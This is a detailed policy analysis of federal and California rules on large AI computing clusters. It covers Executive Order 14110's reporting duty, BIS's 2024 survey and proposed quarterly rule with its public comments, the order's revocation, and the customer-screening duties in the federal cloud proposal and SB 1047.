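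In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest centralised ones. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held through 2026, the gap would still be about 250-fold. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that these networks would gather enough chips to catch up before 2030, although the methods would probably work at that scale.

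Templar, the largest active network it found, achieved 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that implies a capacity of about 3 × 10^18, or 3% of the threshold. Templar would therefore have fallen below the threshold even under a rule that counted all its machines together. It is also hard to say who would have had to report in a network of volunteers.

Location matters more for a company with several medium-sized sites. Suppose it has four, each with a capacity of 5 × 10^19 operations per second. None would be reportable under the order, but together they would have the capacity of Colossus in March 2025. If low-communication training needed 1.5 times the usual computation, the company could match an ordinary run of 10^26 operations in about 22 days at 40% utilisation. Hardware on that scale cost roughly $7 billion in early 2025, so few companies could afford it. Kryś and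 colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, since low-communication training lets a developer spread its chips across sites but doesn't reduce how many it needs.

Dropping the location condition, as California and BIS did, would bring in these four sites only if the links between them were fast enough. To cover them regardless of link speed, a regulator could add up all the AI computing capacity a company controls. That would avoid the argument about ports and paths, but it would also count scattered sites that only run finished models. It would not add together machines that belong to separate cloud providers, even if one customer rented them all for a single run. The capacity threshold in US export controls has its own provision for linked data centres.

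## The federal duty to report large clusters

Executive Order 14110 required very little information about a cluster that met its technical test. Section 4.2(a)(ii) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed one. They would have to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The section did not require customers' names, chip inventories or security arrangements.

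The order's duty for model developers covered only companies but required them to report much more. A developer would have to report its training plans, who held its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), how it protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws. It would have to do so "on an ongoing basis". The cluster duty did not include those words, so a single report for each cluster might have been enough.

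Neither duty took effect until the Secretary imposed it, and the order gave the Secretary 90 days to do so. The law firm Morrison Foerster predicted in *The AI Executive Order* that some companies would build clusters just below the threshold, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government. The firm also asked whether the president could compel these reports. An executive order can impose duties on private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power to do so.

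### The Defense Production Act

The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

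BIS regularly uses the power to survey industries. BIS's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 filing about the survey programme, lists recent surveys of drug ingredients, flu vaccines and older types of computer chip. Companies must answer the surveys, most of which cover topics such as employment, finances, supply chains and production.

The legal dispute was over whether reports on AI serve the "national defense" as the Act defines it. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster set out these provisions but did not answer the question. The definition is broad, but most large AI models are commercial products, and an opponent could reasonably argue that Congress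 did not mean to cover them.

Officials' public statements did not always support their case for using the Defense Production Act. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying that regulators wanted to know AI systems were safe before companies released them to the public. That is a good reason for a product-safety law, but the Act is not a product-safety law.

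BIS gave a more military justification in the Federal Register in September 2024. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most powerful models to stay competitive. BIS therefore wanted to count the companies that had such models or the hardware to train them, in case the government needed to stimulate development. It also argued that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure against cyberattack, and what an adversary could do with them.

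The cluster duty probably had a stronger legal basis than the model duty. Counting the installations that can train large models is similar to counting the factories that can make a vaccine, which is ordinary work for a BIS survey. Asking a company whether its model helps people make biological weapons departs further from that work. Both duties were open to the objection that a permanent reporting duty is harder to describe as a "study" than a survey with an end date. No court appears to have ruled on these questions before the order ended.

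### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Stanford University event. Its summary of her remarks mentions large models and safety testing but not clusters. But a White House fact sheet from 29 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), states that developers "must likewise report large computing clusters able to train these systems".

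According to the Federal Register, BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the respondents as "major AI developers and compute providers". Both descriptions could be right, because companies such as Google and Microsoft develop models and also provide compute. But if BIS chose recipients only by their models, it would have missed any company that owned a large cluster and trained nothing on it, and a separate cluster duty matters most for those companies.

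BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a September press release, calls this a "pilot survey". Comments from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) on how BIS should revise the survey's questions suggest some of its contents. The topics SIIA discussed all concern models: the choice of performance benchmarks, tests for dangerous capabilities, the role of outside evaluators and the idea of a "pause" in development.

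The government disclosed almost nothing about what companies reported. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (October 2024) states that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their training plans and "large computing clusters they possess". The U.S. Department of Commerce used the same words, and neither gave any numbers, company names or locations.

The October statement implies that at least one company had reported a cluster, yet BIS's September estimate of zero to 15 companies over the thresholds had allowed for none. Perhaps some companies reported clusters that were under the threshold. BIS may also not have settled how to count operations, and that month, whether any known site exceeded the threshold depended on whether operations were counted at 8 or 16 bits.

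Much of the secrecy comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. BIS therefore publishes survey results only as totals. With so few companies involved, competitors might have been able to work out one company's capacity even from a total.

BIS's 2025 filing lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", probably this survey, among those it had conducted, but gives no findings. BIS typically delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of the request for a survey. Counting from January 2024, that would have been between January and July 2025, by which time the order was no longer in effect.

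### The quarterly process BIS proposed

The September 2024 proposal would have replaced the one-off survey with a standing duty to report. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The cluster could be anywhere, so an American company would have had to report one in Malaysia as well as one in Texas. The proposal seems not to have covered a foreign company that owned an American data centre without a US subsidiary.

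A company would have had to notify BIS by email if it was acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a large cluster, or planned to within six months. The same process would have applied to large training runs. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If BIS told the company that a notice or answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could have sent it back again. The company would have had seven days to answer follow-up questions clarifying an answer, though BIS could have extended that deadline. A company with no further activities would have had to confirm this for seven quarters, after which it could have stopped filing until it had something to report.

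Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company decided that March to buy a cluster for delivery in September. The dates of BIS's actions in this example are invented.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company sends its first notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends questions |
| 31 May | Answers are due |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
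| 24 June | The corrected answer is due |
| 1 July | BIS asks the company to clarify something |
| 8 July | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The company sends its second notice, covering plans up to 15 January 2026, and lists the cluster again |
| 15 October | The company reports the September delivery |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The company confirms each quarter that it has nothing to report |

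Each notice covered the next six months and companies filed every three months, so BIS would usually have heard about a planned cluster twice before it opened. The seven confirmations would have helped BIS tell a company with no plans from one that had stopped reporting.

It was unclear whether owners of existing clusters had to report them. The order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but the proposed regulation covered "coming into possession" of one, which happens only once. Read literally, the regulation would have required nothing from a company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect. BIS evidently did not intend this, because it wrote in the preamble (the explanation published with the proposed regulation) that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information every quarter. Three trade associations asked whether owners had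 to keep reporting the same cluster. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), suggested that an owner with no new developments should only have to confirm that the cluster was still running.

BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. If the rule covered 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each. The average BIS survey takes a company 11 hours.

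### What BIS planned to ask cluster owners

The proposed regulation listed four topics that BIS's questions had to address:

- activities related to training, developing or producing large models, and the security of the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and any safety measures connected with it
- other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security"

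All four topics are about models, although BIS could perhaps have stretched the end of the fourth to cover a cluster. BIS presented all four as requirements of the order, but the order contains only the first three.

A cluster's location and total computing power appear only in the preamble, where BIS repeats the order's instructions. The regulation did not require a company to report either in its quarterly notice. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list of topics was not exhaustive. But a company that rented out its entire cluster would have received questions about model weights and red-teaming that it mostly couldn't answer, and BIS might not have asked where the cluster was.

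This looks more like an oversight than a decision to drop the duty. The proposal's title mentions computing clusters, and BIS wrote that it wanted to know which companies had the necessary hardware. BIS probably adapted a questionnaire for model developers and added cluster owners to the recipients.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked in its comment on the proposal for a fifth topic covering the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters (MIRI, 2024). This one-line addition would have fixed the omission, though MIRI also wanted BIS to ask for much more than the order did.

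### The public comments

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Industry's main complaint was that quarterly reporting was too frequent. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them only once. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

All three associations thought BIS's estimate of the hours was too low, but none offered its own. The lowest average that BIS's figures allow is 333 hours per company, which the Chamber mistakenly described as the maximum. If the same 5,000 hours were divided among five companies, each would spend an average of 1,000. The Chamber said companies would have to involve their computing infrastructure, modelling, evaluation, red-teaming, business forecasting and legal teams.

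Most of that work concerns models. An owner already knows where its cluster is and can calculate its capacity from the chips it bought. Even the whole proposal would have cost little for companies of this size. BIS values survey time at $57.78 an hour, so 5,000 hours would cost about $289,000. Even at 20 times that figure, the entire industry would spend less than $6 million, while the hardware for one cluster at the threshold cost roughly $3.5 billion in early 2025. A start-up with that much hardware could presumably afford to comply, despite SIIA's concern about start-ups.

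Less frequent reporting would have worked better for clusters than for training runs, since a large data centre usually takes more than six months to build. Two notices a year, each covering the next six months, would leave no gap. With only one, BIS would get no advance notice of plans for the second half of the year unless it extended the planning period to twelve months.

MIRI thought the quarterly schedule was generally appropriate but wanted companies to report unexpected changes of plan promptly, for example within one business week. Otherwise, a company might have an incentive to start a risky training run just after filing its report. This is a much smaller problem with clusters, which are hard to build in secret between two reports.

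The more serious objections were about security. BIS proposed to collect the notices by email. SIIA pointed out that a company might send an encrypted attachment and then email the password separately, so anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls and suggested an existing government portal for software security as a model. CCIA also wanted something safer than email and asked BIS to collect as little data as possible. CCIA and the Chamber wanted an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

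Supporters of reporting shared some of these worries. MIRI warned that a leak would be a "large security liability" for the data centres, but argued that the answer was to protect the information rather than collect too little of it. It proposed several levels of confidentiality, with the locations of model weights and the details of cybersecurity measures probably at the highest.

The danger of a register would depend mainly on what it contains. Epoch AI has located many of the largest sites from public evidence, so a foreign intelligence service would learn little from a list of their addresses. The three facts reported under the order would be more sensitive for smaller or less conspicuous clusters. A register that also recorded which sites held the most valuable weights, and how each was guarded, would be a very attractive target.

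MIRI's own proposals would have produced a register closer to the second kind. It wanted BIS to collect the types and numbers of chips in each cluster, the connections between them, planned expansions, power use and recent hardware sales. It also wanted to know how each cluster's work was split between training and inference, which providers could report only if they knew what their customers were doing. MIRI also made a request about emergency shutdown, citing a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to turn off the electricity.

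Under its own proposal, BIS would have had to rely on what owners reported. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that works on risks from AI, proposed a way to check those reports through a national registry of large clusters and their individual chips. Data centres would report their chips, chip-makers would report large sales, and developers would report the hardware they had used. BIS could then compare the three. If a chip-maker had sold 60,000 chips to a company that reported only 20,000, BIS would know to ask about the rest.

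Employees could provide another check. Chaudhry asked for a confidential channel for workers to report national security risks. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended a voluntary one for company staff and third parties.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, supported collecting the data but objected to thresholds based on computing power. It wanted thresholds based on performance, because a model trained with less computation might perform better and pose a greater risk than a larger one. This criticism is reasonable for thresholds that apply to models, but it is hard to see how to apply it to clusters, which have no abilities to test beyond the speed of their machines and network. The Center also worried about open-source projects in which nobody clearly owns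 the weights, a problem that rarely arises with hardware.

CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to adopt a consistent method of counting computation, and both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SIIA described the principles as a way to calculate the computation used for a model. Neither association discussed which numerical precision to use when measuring a cluster.

None of the three trade associations disputed BIS's authority to require the reports. SIIA came closest, asking BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defence. The associations may have thought that a legal challenge was unnecessary with an election less than four weeks away, or that a lighter rule was easier to obtain.

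BIS never published a reply to the comments. Agencies normally respond when they issue a final rule, and BIS did not issue one for this proposal. In the proposal, BIS had already partly addressed some of the requests by promising confidentiality under the Defense Production Act and a simple notification for companies with nothing new to report. BIS's 2025 filing adds that the Commerce Department will use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to protect survey answers.

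### Revocation

Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) noted that by November 2024 President-elect Trump had said he would rescind the order. BIS did not finish the rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and the inauguration.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of President Biden's executive actions. In it, he accused the previous administration of spreading unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices through the federal government, but gave no reason specific to AI.

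Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave a reason specific to AI by describing existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. It made sustaining American dominance in AI national policy. It also directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with that policy. The order did not mention computing clusters or explain why reporting them would hold back innovation.

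The September 2024 proposal appears to have lapsed. It would have added Executive Order 14110 to the legal authorities cited in the survey regulations, but BIS's published copy of those regulations does not cite the order. The quarterly duty therefore never took effect, and the January 2024 survey seems to have been the only time the federal government used the order to make companies report their clusters.

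The legal authority for that survey comes from the Defense Production Act and survived the revocation. The Act needs periodic renewal, and Morrison Foerster counted 53 reauthorisations by 2023. While it remains in force, BIS could presumably send cluster owners another mandatory survey without a new law, and could include companies that train no models. In June 2025, BIS invited comments on extending the approval for its industry surveys. It received one comment, which it judged unrelated to the surveys.

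## Customer-screening duties in the federal cloud proposal and SB 1047

Two US proposals would have required companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. Under the rule BIS proposed on 29 January 2024, cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large models. Section 22604 of California's SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to screen any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The federal rule would have covered a very large number of accounts, most of them small, while the California bill would have covered only a few very large ones.

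### Executive Order 13984

The federal proposal began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The duty to report clusters rested instead on the Defense Production Act.

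The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but had proposed nothing when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two years later. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of that order added two duties to the plan. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the duties from both orders into one proposal.

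### The Customer Identification Program

Every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have needed written procedures for identifying its customers, called a Customer Identification Program (CIP), even for free trials. A foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the same kind of check as a foreign AI company renting 50,000 chips.

The provider would first have had to work out whether a customer was foreign. BIS used much the same definition of an American as in its later reporting proposal, so anyone located in the United States counted. For a company, the provider also had to look at the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. If the customer and all the beneficial owners were American, the rule required nothing more. Otherwise the provider had to obtain the following before opening the account:

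- the customer's name and address, and for a company the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

The last item is odd because an account has no usage records before it is opened. BIS presumably meant providers to collect these records as customers used their accounts.

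The provider would then have checked the information, using documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS left the method to each provider and decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it thought would be too burdensome. Each CIP would have had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Once a year they would have certified to BIS that their CIPs were up to date and reported how many foreign accounts they could not verify.

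BIS was inconsistent about whether providers had to collect data from American customers. The preamble states that providers must collect the minimum data from all prospective customers, but the regulation itself lists those data only for foreign ones. Either way, a provider would have had to ask every customer something to identify the foreign ones.

A provider could have applied for an exemption from the CIP rules if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse. Such a programme would look for and respond to "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents. The exemption did not cover the duty to report AI training.

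### Foreign resellers

The proposal would have treated US resellers as providers, though they could have adopted the CIP of the company whose services they resold. Because BIS could not regulate foreign resellers as directly, the proposal made their US suppliers responsible for them. A US provider could have done business only with foreign resellers that had their own CIPs. The provider would have had to certify those CIPs to BIS every year and supply a copy within ten days if asked.

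A provider had to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working CIP or was making no honest effort to prevent hacking. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS estimated that explaining the rules to resellers would take a manager at each provider about three weeks. BIS had no figures on the number of foreign resellers because only the providers knew.

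SB 1047 had no equivalent. If a reseller rented the machines, the operator would have had to screen the reseller as its customer. The reseller would have had duties of its own only if it "operated" the cluster, which a firm that merely sells access probably does not. The company training the model could therefore have stayed unknown to the operator.

### The 15-day report on training runs

The second part of the federal proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A provider would have had to report any transaction that "results or could result" in such training, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The duty also covered proposed transactions, so some reports would have been due before training began.

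The duty depended on what the provider knew. BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from the export-control regulations, which include awareness of a high probability that something is true as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a provider disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that rented 60,000 chips to a foreign AI company for three months and deliberately avoided asking why could not safely have claimed ignorance. BIS also wanted each provider to describe the tools it used to detect reportable training runs.

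BIS gave four examples of reportable transactions. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. A third transaction becomes reportable only after training has started, when changes to the training procedure give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet the technical conditions. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in a third company's building. There the company doing the training has to report, whereas California's SB 1047 would have placed its duties on whoever operated the cluster.

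The preamble describes a short report containing the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, but the regulation would also have required the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model weights. The provider would also have had to list any security incident in the previous four years that had exposed model weights or source code. BIS estimated that a report would take about 20 minutes, which seems much too low because most providers would have had to get the security information from the customer.

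The deadlines for resellers could also conflict. A foreign reseller had to report to its American provider within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about the training. The provider had to pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller learned of a training run six weeks after the transaction, the provider's deadline would already have passed.

### Two conditions in the interim test

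Executive Order 14110 left it to the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models could be used in cyberattacks. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied only to models that required more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster that met the order's capacity, networking and location tests. The table shows three hypothetical training runs by foreign customers, each in a single data centre at 40% utilisation.

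| Training compute | Capacity of the cluster | Time needed | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^20 | 29 days | Yes |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^20 | 7 days | No, too little training compute |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^19 | 116 days | No, the cluster is too small |

The first and third customers could end up with the same model, but the third would avoid a report by renting a quarter of the capacity for four times as long. The test for foreign customers required both enough compute and a large enough cluster, so the cluster condition could only exempt training runs that met the compute condition. By contrast, the Biden administration required American companies to report either a sufficiently large model or a sufficiently large cluster.

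BIS did not carry this test over to its proposal. It planned to publish the technical conditions later, in separate rules that it could update as the technology changed. It mentioned a minimum amount of training compute as one possible condition but did not mention clusters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture transactions involving all sufficiently large models, whatever their use. That is probably right, because almost any large general-purpose model can help with some of the activities on BIS's list, such as writing disinformation or finding flaws in software.

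### Section 22604 of SB 1047

The California bill placed duties on operators of clusters above the capacity threshold, but they had to act only when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". A company that kept its cluster for its own use had no customers to screen.

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an operator needed written policies for doing six things:

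1. obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
3. repeat both checks before each further use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing power
4. keep the IP addresses from which the customer reached the cluster, with dates and times
5. keep records of these actions for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request
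6. be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

SB 1047 did not require the operator of a computing cluster to report customers. If a customer said it was about to train a covered model, the operator could record the answer and continue providing service. The bill required the developer to test and protect the model, so the operator's records would mainly have helped the Attorney General find developers who were not doing so.

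An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one. Penalties for related violations were capped at $10 million, which would have taken about a hundred violations to reach. By definition, a newly trained covered model cost more than $100 million in computing, so even a $100,000 penalty was less than 0.1% of what a customer training one might pay. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for damages or an order to comply, which might have worried operators more.

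The federal penalties were far heavier. Under IEEPA, a provider could have faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million rental, the maximum would have been $200 million. Someone who broke the rules wilfully could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

| | Federal proposal | SB 1047, final text |
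|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | All customers who use enough computing power |
| Minimum size of cluster | None | 10^20 operations per second |
| When the checks happen | Before the account opens | Unclear |
| Reports to government | Foreign training runs, within 15 days; yearly certification | None, but records available on request |
| Foreign resellers | Must have their own CIPs | Not mentioned |
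| How long to keep records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
| Ability to shut customers down | Not required | Required |
| Largest civil penalty | $250,000 or twice the transaction | $100,000 per violation, $10 million for related ones |

### Ambiguities in the California trigger

SB 1047 is inconsistent about when screening must happen. Its duties apply "when a customer utilizes" enough computing power, but the first two concern a "prospective" customer, who has not used any yet. The third duty requires repeat checks "prior to each utilization", so the legislature probably meant the first checks to come beforehand too. Screening beforehand works for a customer who signs a contract for a whole training run, but it is harder to apply to one who rents month by month and passes 10^26 operations in the fourth month. A careful operator would have screened every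 large customer at the start, as the federal proposal clearly required for foreign ones.

The word "sufficient" is also imprecise, because the bill sets no time limit. A customer renting 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 operations after about eight years, so in a sense 1,000 chips are sufficient to train a covered model. An operator would presumably have looked at the total in the contract, chips multiplied by hours, but the bill does not state this.

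An operator would also have had to estimate cost, because a model trained from scratch was covered only if the computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices. With the same chips, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but only about $87 million, below the threshold, at $1.25. The bill left this assessment to the developer, so the operator would have had to guess what its customer would later conclude. As computing became cheaper, fewer customers using just over 10^26 operations would have met the cost test.

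Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, makes the trigger even harder to apply. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model. A cluster that takes 29 days to perform 10^26 operations takes only about nine to perform 3 × 10^25. The bill does not specify whether "sufficient to train a covered model" refers to 10^26 operations or 3 × 10^25.

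A reasonable argument for the lower amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, is that the bill's definition of a developer treats fine-tuning on this scale as one way of performing the "initial training" of a covered model. But this amount is enough only for a customer who already has a covered model to fine-tune. An operator could not have known whether a customer had one without asking, and asking is part of the screening the threshold was supposed to trigger. The safe course would have been to screen everyone who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

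The trigger also covered customers who were not training models. A company that used 10^26 operations to run a chatbot would have used enough computing to train a covered model, so the operator would have had to identify it and ask about its intentions. This seems sensible, since customers do not always describe their work accurately, but operators would have had to screen more customers than the bill's language about training might suggest.

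### How the California text changed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. By late March, the section on cluster operators already required them to collect customers' personal information, keep records for seven years and have a way to shut down a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's spring analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, quotes the definition of a computing cluster word for word as it appears in the final text. The legislature amended the bill at least eight times between March and July, but did not change the 10^20 capacity threshold after that analysis.

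The question that operators had to ask changed between versions of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024). The summary in an April version describes a duty to assess whether the customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. By July the word was "train". The later wording better fits the trigger, which was the computing power needed for training. But it dropped a question that might have been useful, since a customer can rent a cluster to run a dangerous model that someone else trained.

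When the bill reached the California Assembly, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, described the duties as "know your customer" requirements and included the shutdown capability among them. The amendments it lists mostly concern developers and the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

The operators' duties changed most between the version of 3 July and the one the legislature passed at the end of August.

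| | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Public price list for cluster access | Required | Dropped |
| Who could ask for an operator's records | Frontier Model Division or Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Limits on collecting personal data | None | Operators may ask companies for corporate contact details |
| Minimum cost of a fine-tuned covered model | None | More than $10 million |
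| Civil penalty for a first violation by an operator | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute | Up to $50,000 |

The price list had little to do with safety. The July version of SB 1047 required cluster operators to publish a "transparent, uniform" schedule of prices and forbade unlawful discrimination in pricing, though operators could still give discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. On a California Senate web page, Wiener's office presented the requirement alongside the bill's plan for a public computing cluster that start-ups and researchers could use. A uniform price would have been awkward for an industry whose largest customers negotiate long partnerships with their suppliers. The clause also made access to a cluster subject to "the developer's terms of service", so the drafters seem to have copied it from a neighbouring clause about models.

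For a model that cost $100 million to train, the July version of SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The final text reduced the maximum for a first violation to $50,000. It kept the penalty of up to 10% of training cost for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. It did not expressly limit that penalty to developers, so the Attorney General might have tried to use it against an operator in a serious case.

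### Privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, objected to SB 1047's screening duties in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. It opposed collecting customers' personal information and keeping records for seven years, and said the bill did not make clear how the Attorney General and other agencies could demand this information. Its formal position was "support if amended", but the amendment it wanted would have removed everything except the public computing cluster.

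The final text partly addressed this objection. Only the Attorney General could ask for the records, and an operator could have a corporate customer give corporate rather than individual contact details. That clause is clumsily worded, since it permits operators to limit what they collect but does not require it. The high threshold was probably a better protection, because hardly any private individual rents tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and a cloud provider would want to know who such a customer was anyway.

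Privacy is a more serious problem for the federal proposal, which applied to every foreign account, however small. Some commenters on the 2021 notice asked BIS to respect European and Californian data-protection law. BIS replied that its proposal was consistent with the government's national and international obligations because the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. It did not explain which exemption applied to which data. It did require providers to give only employees who needed the records access to them, and it asked for ideas on how to verify identity while protecting privacy.

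### Cost

Most commenters in 2021 expected substantial costs and asked for flexibility. BIS responded by letting each provider design its own customer identification program to suit its size and risks, and by offering the exemption to providers that deterred abuse in other ways. It estimated that the total annual cost would be between about $270,000 and $171.7 million.

The range is so wide because BIS knew little about the industry. It estimated that checking one new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. The low estimate assumes that 20 providers each open 100 accounts a year that need checking, or 2,000 for the whole American cloud industry, which is hard to believe. The high estimate assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 accounts each. BIS reached that count by including every American telecommunications reseller, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

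Both estimates are probably wrong about the number of accounts at the largest companies. BIS judged that four providers dominate the market, and one of them might well open 100,000 foreign accounts in a year. At $39 each, the checks would cost it $3.9 million, which is small for a company that size. A small reseller would find the fixed costs harder to bear. BIS estimated that writing a customer identification program (CIP) alone would take 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440.

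The California duties would have cost much less in total. An operator would have screened only customers with very large contracts, and the few days of staff time this took would be negligible on a $100 million contract. The shutdown capability might have needed some engineering work, but operators can usually already cut off customers that stop paying.

### Foreign customers and evasion

The "special measures" in Executive Order 13984 would let the Secretary of Commerce forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or for anyone in a particular foreign country. Some commenters warned BIS that foreign customers might respond by moving to providers based in other countries. BIS answered that the Secretary would have to consult other departments first and consider whether a measure put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. No measure could last more than a year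 without renewal.

This answers the objection to special measures but not the same objection to ordinary identity checks. A foreign customer who wants one small server can easily find another supplier and may switch to avoid the paperwork, while someone who needs 50,000 recent AI chips has far fewer alternatives. Providers would therefore probably lose the most business among small accounts, which matter least for AI training.

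BIS also accepted an industry request to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. This limited the harm to their business abroad but weakened the rule, because an American company could serve foreign customers through a subsidiary. A subsidiary that resold access to its parent's machines would arguably count as a foreign reseller and need its own CIP, but one that owned a data centre abroad might have no duties at all.

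Other commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity verification. The objection is strong for small accounts, which a hacker can open with a stolen card and abandon a week later. It is weaker for AI training, because a customer who has to pay large sums over several weeks would find it harder to pose as someone else. A front company with real money and paperwork could still pass the checks. Checking its beneficial owners would help only if they told the truth or the provider investigated them.

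### Shutting down lawful work

The Electronic Frontier Foundation also worried that officials could use SB 1047's shutdown capability against models with "perfectly legal or legitimate purposes". The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they should. It gave the Attorney General no power to order a shutdown without going to court.

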